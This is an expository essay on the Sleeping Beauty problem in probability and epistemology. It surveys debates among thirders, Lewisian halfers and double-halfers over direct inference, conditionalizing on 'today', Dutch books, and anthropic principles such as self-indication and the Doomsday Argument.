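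Ackermans argues that the fault lies in the derivation of 5/8. Its first outcome, a single waking on a day whose toss lands heads, occurs exactly when Monday's toss lands heads, so assigning it a probability of 1/2 is the halfer's answer to the original puzzle. The two figures of 1/4 matter little, since the total exceeds 1/2 as long as the middle outcome is possible and today might be Tuesday. A thirder who rejects 1/2 for Monday's toss therefore has no reason to accept Pust's derivation.

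That would still leave a stand-off if the thirder had no reason to reject it. Ackermans bases such a reason on what Beauty learns by waking. Since the experimenters never wake her on Tuesday after heads, she knows that either Monday's toss lands tails or today is Monday. He uses a theorem about statements of the form "A or F" to argue that this is inadmissible evidence about Monday's toss.

Wallmann and Hawthorne (2018), in *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles*, proved the theorem. Suppose one's credence in A equals its known chance r, which is neither 0 nor 1, and one is not yet certain of "A or F". Let s be one's credence in F given that A is false. On learning "A or F", one's credence in A becomes:

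1 / (1 + s × (1 − r)/r)

This is always higher than r, because s is below 1. For Beauty, let A be the claim that Monday's toss lands tails and F the claim that today is Monday. Then r is 1/2, so her credence in tails rises to 1/(1 + s) and her credence in heads falls to s/(1 + s). If, before taking her waking into account, she thinks Monday and Tuesday equally likely given heads, s is 1/2 and her credence in heads is exactly 1/3. If s is 0.9, her credence in heads is about 0.47. For Ackermans's argument, the drop below 1/2 is enough, because it makes the evidence inadmissible.

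The theorem has some strange consequences, however. Wallmann and Hawthorne imagine John and Maria watching a game of dice, where the chance of a seven on the next throw is 1/6. John tells Maria that if a seven comes up, he will buy her dinner. Logicians can read his statement as "either no seven comes up or John buys dinner", which has the form that the theorem covers. If Maria thought the probability of dinner given a seven was 1/2, her credence in a seven should fall to 1/11. If she thought John so stingy that this probability was only 0.01, her credence should fall to 1/501. It is hard to believe that an offer of dinner is such strong evidence about a pair of dice.

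Hawthorne thinks that the statements in such cases really should defeat direct inferences, but Wallmann thinks that many of them should not, and that the Bayesian account of direct inference is therefore wrong. A later paper, *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference*, finds that the problem persists in a richer mathematical framework designed for probabilities of probabilities. A halfer could side with Wallmann and deny that the theorem settles anything about Beauty.

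That would not help much, because John can make his offer whether or not a seven is coming, then wait for the throw and keep his word. Wallmann and Hawthorne themselves suggest that such a promise, understood as a causal claim, need not change Maria's credence in a seven. Beauty's waking, by contrast, does depend on the coin, since the experimenters let her sleep through Tuesday after heads. If she could have been asleep today, learning that she is awake rules out a real possibility, and the theorem describes an ordinary case of this.

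The halfer can dispute that "if". To apply the theorem, we must say what Beauty's credence would be without the information that she has been woken. Ackermans does this by imagining her asleep but dreaming lucidly. He considers an objection, suggested by Pust, that evidence can defeat a direct inference only if some rational person could start with a credence equal to the chance and then change it on learning that evidence. Here the person would have to conditionalize on a claim about "today", and Pust has argued elsewhere that nobody can do this.

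Ackermans rejects both parts of the objection. He argues that one can compare what a rational person should believe with the evidence to what a rational person should believe without it, even if the two live in different possible worlds, so the two credences need not belong to one person at successive times. He also points to several accounts of how to conditionalize on claims about the present day, and thinks that their plausibility counts against Pust's argument. He concedes that his own case may not be conclusive.

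His first answer is stronger, because whether evidence supports a claim does not usually depend on whether anyone could have acquired it in a particular order. But the answer still requires a credence in heads for someone who lacks the information that she is awake, and it will not persuade a halfer who thinks such a standpoint is irrelevant to Beauty's position.

Even so, Ackermans has shown that double-halfers are worse off than thirders. A thirder can explain why Beauty's evidence is inadmissible for Monday's toss and then use the chance to set Beauty's credence about today's toss. A double-halfer has to hold that the evidence is admissible for Monday's toss but inadmissible for the fair coin that Beauty may be about to toss herself. Pust argues that thirders have no argument for their combination of claims, but gives none for the double-halfers' combination.

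Double-halfers also face a difficulty that does not depend on admissibility. Suppose Beauty gives today's toss a 5/8 probability of landing heads, and the experimenters are about to tell her the day. If they say Monday, a double-halfer's credence drops to 1/2. It also drops to 1/2 if they say Tuesday, because Tuesday's toss is fair and affects nothing. She knows in advance that either answer will lower her credence to 1/2, yet she stays at 5/8 until she hears it. A Lewisian halfer avoids this problem because her credence moves to 2/3 on hearing "Monday" and to 1/2 on hearing "Tuesday", and these average to 5/8 when her credence in Monday is 3/4. Double-halfers can reply that they never accepted conditionalization on the day, but here that means ignoring a credence that Beauty already knows she will reach.

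## Whether being awake now is evidence, and the link to anthropic reasoning

Horgan had earlier argued for 1/3 by treating "I am awake now" as evidence about the coin. Pust criticized this argument in 2008, three years before he turned to direct inference.

### Setting aside the fact that one is awake

In Horgan's argument, Beauty wakes and sets aside the fact that she is awake. She still knows that the coin is fair and that today is Monday or Tuesday. This leaves four combinations of coin and day, each with probability 1/4. She then adds back the fact that she is awake, which rules out heads on Tuesday. The other three combinations remain equally probable, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

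All of this happens at one moment. Beauty never had a credence of 1/4 in any of the four combinations, because on Sunday she knew that it was Sunday, and once awake she knows that she is awake. Horgan calls the 1/4 values preliminary probabilities.

Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, replied to Horgan that such a probability is the degree of belief that would be rational in some possible situation. He argued that a rational person is never in a position to doubt that she is conscious now, so "I am awake now" always has a probability of 1, whereas Horgan's calculation starts it at 3/4.

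Horgan answered that it does not matter whether anyone could be in that position, because a body of information can support a claim to degree 1/4 even if nobody could have only that information. Pust replied in 2013 that if degrees of support are to constrain what a rational person believes, they conflict with essential parts of Horgan's argument on any of the three main theories of beliefs about "now" and "today".

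Horgan and Mahtani (2013), in *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, offered a new argument for 1/3, which they consider immune to two of Pust's 2008 objections. Horgan (2015) explains in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II* that the argument's central rule extends conditionalization by letting Beauty divide her credence among possibilities that were not open to her earlier, and by letting her set aside something she already knows and then conditionalize on it. Pust objected again in 2014, and Horgan replied that the argument needed elaborating but survived.

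Outside this puzzle, people often set old evidence aside. A detective who has known about a fingerprint for weeks can still ask how strongly it points to the butler by imagining that she does not know about it. Pust argues that nobody can set aside her own consciousness in this way.

An example that Ackermans uses for another purpose helps to test this. Suppose a prisoner has no idea which day of June it is. Her captor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads and today is not 1 June, the captor will kill her instantly five seconds later. Five seconds pass and she is alive. Of the 60 equally likely combinations of coin and day, 31 remain, and only one of them has heads, so her credence in heads should fall to 1/31. Her survival is strong evidence for tails, even though she could never have found out that she was dead.

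Pust can accept this, because five seconds earlier the prisoner could doubt that she would survive. Beauty had no such doubt on Sunday, since she was certain to wake at least once. Horgan's argument lacks someone who can be uncertain whether the experimenters will wake Beauty today.

### A Beauty who dreams before she wakes

Ackermans's 2026 paper describes such a person. He has Beauty dream lucidly early on both mornings, so she knows she is dreaming. She is conscious in the dream, so Pust's first objection does not apply to her. She does not know what day it is, because the experimenters erase her memories of Monday.

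She has the dream whichever way the coin lands, so her credence in heads while dreaming should be 1/2. When the experimenters wake her, she can rule out the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, which she couldn't do while dreaming. By the same arithmetic as in the two-toss dispute, her credence in heads then falls below 1/2. It falls to exactly 1/3 if she had thought the two days equally likely whichever way the coin landed.

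The argument targets Lewisian halfers and uses little that they reject. If waking gives Beauty no relevant evidence, as Lewis held, then she has the same relevant evidence in the dream as on Sunday, so her credence in heads during the dream must be 1/2. Lewisian halfers also accept conditionalization when Beauty learns what day it is.

Whether dreaming is evidence about the coin toss depends on when Beauty dreams. In *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024), she dreams whenever she is asleep. She sleeps more after heads, so finding herself in a dream is evidence for heads. If each waking lasts 23 hours, she is asleep for 25 of the 48 hours after heads and 2 of the 48 after tails, so her credence in heads while dreaming should be 25/27. Ackermans avoids this result by giving her the same dream each morning.

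A halfer may object that Beauty does not dream in the original problem. But remembering a dream she would have had however the coin landed gives her no evidence about the coin. If credences should depend only on relevant evidence, her credence on waking should be the same with or without the dream. The halfer must then deny either that Beauty can conditionalize on a claim about today or that her credence should follow her evidence.

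### Whether anyone can conditionalize on "today"

Pust took the first way in *Conditionalization and Essentially Indexical Credence* (2012). According to Ackermans, his thesis is that nobody can conditionalize on evidence that only a word like "now" or "today" can express, whichever of the three main accounts of such beliefs is correct. Conditionalization requires an earlier credence in what one later learns. In *A Conflict Between Indexical Credal Transparency & Relevance Confirmation*, Pust says his 2012 result was that one cannot even grasp such a claim at another time. If so, the dreaming Beauty has no credence in what she will learn on waking.

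The ordinary rule clearly needs some restriction. Someone watching an accurate clock at 9:00 is certain that it is not 9:01, and a minute later she is certain that it is. She can't have become certain of this by conditionalizing on something she had given zero probability.

Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, proposes a milder restriction. A passenger on a rollercoaster knows she will soon be at the top of the loop, and when she gets there she believes something new about where she is. Bradley holds that such a foreseen change should never affect one's beliefs about what the world is like, but that someone who was unsure where she was and then finds out should conditionalize as usual.

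This gives Lewis's answers. Beauty foresaw her waking, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she wakes. She is unsure of the day until the experimenters tell her it is Monday, so her credence then rises to 2/3. It also shows why the dream is awkward for a Lewisian halfer. A dreaming Beauty does not know whether the experimenters are about to wake her, so she learns something when they do.

Pust's restriction is harder to believe. Someone who wonders at five to twelve whether today is Monday, and hears at noon that it is, seems to have learned the answer to her question. If Pust is right, both thirders and halfers lose arguments. Ackermans's argument fails, as do Lewis's step from 1/2 to 2/3 and any version of Elga's argument in which Beauty conditionalizes on its being Monday. Double-halfers gain the most, because the rule they are accused of breaking would not apply.

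They still need a reason for keeping heads at 1/2. One candidate is the reflection principle, which says roughly that someone who expects to hold a belief later, without any loss of her faculties, should hold it now. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a forum post, notes that thirders seem to violate it. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, though she expects it to be 1/3 when she wakes. Double-halfers face a similar complaint in the two-toss case, where they foresee that their credence of 5/8 will become 1/2. But the thirder has some excuse, because Beauty loses track of the day between Sunday and her waking, whereas the double-halfer's credence falls during one conversation.

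In his later paper, Pust goes further than he did in 2012 and argues that an ideally rational person is always certain of her own current credences. Whenever she learns something, she therefore also loses a piece of knowledge, because "I am now unsure of this" is replaced by "I am now sure of this". So no two of her possible bodies of knowledge differ only in that one contains a single extra item. The usual account of evidence compares such pairs, and Pust is inclined to reject it.

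That would stop Beauty from setting aside the fact that she is awake, but it would also stop the detective from setting aside the fingerprint. Pust does allow comparisons between two whole bodies of evidence. This seems to let the thirder compare everything the dreaming Beauty knows with everything the waking Beauty knows and judge that the second supports heads less. But without conditionalization, the thirder has no formula to prove it.

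### Schwarz's separation of evidence from updating

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, grants that Beauty's evidence on waking supports 1/3, but argues that the best way for her to update her beliefs leads to 1/2. Ideal rules for updating beliefs assume that the agent keeps her information, which Beauty cannot do if the coin lands tails. So Schwarz asks which way of updating would be most accurate, as judged from Sunday.

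If Beauty looked ahead only to Monday, the best plan would be to wake up certain that it is Monday. After tails, she would be wrongly certain on Tuesday that it is Monday. Schwarz therefore averages over both wakings, weighting them equally.

A standard penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the distance from the truth. With a credence of h in heads, Beauty's penalty is (1 − h)² after heads and h² at each waking after tails. The expected penalties are:

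averaging the two tails wakings: 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × h²

adding them together: 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × 2h²

The first is lowest at h = 1/2 and the second at h = 1/3, so the choice between averaging and adding is the same as the old choice between counting experiments and counting wakings.

Ackermans objects that averaging makes Beauty's credence depend on details of her memory loss that should not matter. In Schwarz's version, she loses her memory of Monday only if the coin lands tails. If she loses it however the coin lands, as in Lewis's version, averaging gives 1/3. If she also loses her memory of Tuesday's waking, as in Elga's, it gives 3/7, because the average now includes what she believes on Wednesday.

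He adds a more extreme case in which Beauty wakes a million times if the coin lands tails, but from the third waking onwards the experimenters immediately tell her what day it is. When she wakes and nobody tells her, averaging gives her a credence of about 0.999998 in heads, although the only added wakings are ones she knows she is not in. Averaging only over wakings she cannot tell apart would return her credence to 1/2 in all these versions. But as Ackermans points out, that rule gives a different answer if Beauty dreams.

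Even if averaging could be repaired, Schwarz's 1/2 is not the answer most halfers wanted, because they hold that waking is no evidence about the coin, while he agrees with thirders that it is. He suggests that some of the disagreement over the puzzle comes from treating the two questions as one.

### Bets and Pust's own answer

Pust has objected to thirder arguments, but he once helped to build an argument for 1/3. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone's credences make acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock had used one to argue for 1/3. Suppose Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 both on Sunday and whenever she wakes, and she accepts any bet she considers fair. On Sunday she bets £3 on tails at even odds, and at each waking she bets £2 on heads at even odds. If the coin lands heads, she loses £3 and wins £2, and if it lands tails, she wins £3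 and loses £2 twice, so she loses £1 either way.

The obvious worry is that one of the bets happens twice after tails. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, rejected Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb's criticism of Hitchcock's argument, but found other serious reasons to doubt the argument. They then constructed a new Dutch book for 1/3 that they thought avoided those problems.

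A Dutch book can easily avoid repeating a bet, at least against a Lewisian halfer. She makes the same £3 bet on Sunday, and after learning that it is Monday she stakes £4 on heads to win £2, which looks fair at a credence of 2/3. She again loses £1 however the coin lands. A double-halfer would refuse the second bet, so this book does not show that 1/3 is the only safe answer.

Pust later defended double-halfers, and Ackermans classes him as one. Pust may have changed his mind after 2008, or he may have constructed an argument for 1/3 without thinking it settled the matter.

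### From wakings to observers

None of the answers looks very extreme in the original puzzle, because its numbers are small. If Beauty instead wakes once after heads and a million times after tails, a thirder's credence in heads on waking is 1/1,000,001. A Lewisian halfer's credence stays at 1/2 on waking, but rises to about 0.999999 when she learns that it is the first day. A double-halfer's credence stays at 1/2 throughout. Bostrom regards the puzzle as a test for theories of self-locating belief.

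Anthropic reasoning raises the same issue about observers, since it concerns what someone can infer about the world from being one of the people in it. Under the self-indication assumption, one of two rules Bostrom named for such reasoning, hypotheses on which more observers exist get more weight, in proportion to the number of observers. If wakings count as observers, tails gets twice the weight of heads, so the credence in heads is 1/3.

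Bostrom's best-known example against this rule is the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two remaining theories, which their evidence supports equally. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories, but a philosopher who follows the rule tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment favoured the first theory by a million to one, he says, the second would still be a million times more likely.

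The self-sampling assumption tells one to reason as if one were a random member of some class of observers, the reference class. It does not favour larger populations as such, so the two theories stay level. Applied to moments of experience, it gives Beauty 1/2 if the class contains only her wakings in the experiment. Adding n other moments, the same however the coin lands, changes her credence in heads to:

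(n + 2) / (3n + 4)

That is 1/2 when n is 0, about 0.36 when n is 8, and close to 1/3 when n is large. The Oscar Seminar's draw from all 72 hours has the same effect as choosing a large class.

Self-sampling also has an unwelcome consequence, the Doomsday Argument. Suppose that humanity will number either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, that these are equally likely, and that one is roughly the hundred-billionth human. A random human is a thousand times more likely to have that place in the smaller population, so the odds become a thousand to one in favour of humanity ending early. The Lewisian halfer makes the same inference when she raises her credence in heads on learning that it is Monday, and Bradley defends both inferences. Self-indication cancels the effect, because it has already favoured the larger population by a thousand to one. The thirder returns to 1/2 on learning that it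 is Monday for the same reason.

Jacob Ross argued in 2010 that it is difficult for a thirder to keep 1/3 for Beauty without siding with the presumptuous philosopher. He held that the standard arguments for 1/3 lead to what he called the Generalized Thirder Principle, which Weatherson (2013) quotes in full in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty*. Under this principle, Beauty's credence in each hypothesis is proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of times she wakes if it is true.

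The principle conflicts with countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an endless list of exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Suppose there is a chance of 1/2 that Beauty wakes twice, 1/4 that she wakes four times, 1/8 that she wakes eight times, and so on. Each chance multiplied by its number of wakings is 1, so under the principle she should have equal credence in infinitely many hypotheses. Her credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 0 if each is 0 and to infinity if each is greater than 0.

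Weatherson agrees that this is a serious problem for the principle but denies that every argument for 1/3 leads to it. Like Elga, he gives heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday equal credence. He then compares heads-and-Monday with tails-and-Tuesday, the last waking in each case. After the experiment, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. Looking back at her last waking, she has learned only that it was on Monday if the coin landed heads and on Tuesday if it landed tails. So her credence in heads at that waking, given that information, should also have been 1/2. All three possibilities then get equal credence, which makes her credence in heads 1/3 when she wakes.

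If tails brings three wakings, this argument covers only the first and the last. It permits credences of 1/5 each in heads, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Wednesday, and 2/5 in tails-and-Tuesday, whereas Ross's principle requires 1/4 for heads. So Weatherson does break the link that Ross saw. But it seems arbitrary to favour the middle waking, and anyone who treats the three tails wakings alike must again assign 1/4 to heads.

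Pust's objections affect only some of this reasoning. In 2007 he, Kaila Draper and Paul Draper argued, in response to an argument for many universes, that one's own existence cannot coherently be evidence. Their argument can easily be extended, although the paper does not do so, to reject any defence of self-indication that starts with a probability below 1 for "I exist" and then conditionalizes on it. It does not affect someone who adopts self-indication as a basic rule for assigning credences, or who supports it with bets, because neither approach involves conditionalizing in this way.

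The Doomsday Argument also seems to survive, even if Pust's 2012 thesis is correct. That thesis concerns claims tied to a particular time, and a person can understand "I am roughly the hundred-billionth human" on any day of her life. His 2011 objection does not apply to the presumptuous philosopher, because it blocks only direct inference, which requires a known probability, and nobody knows an objective chance for either theory.
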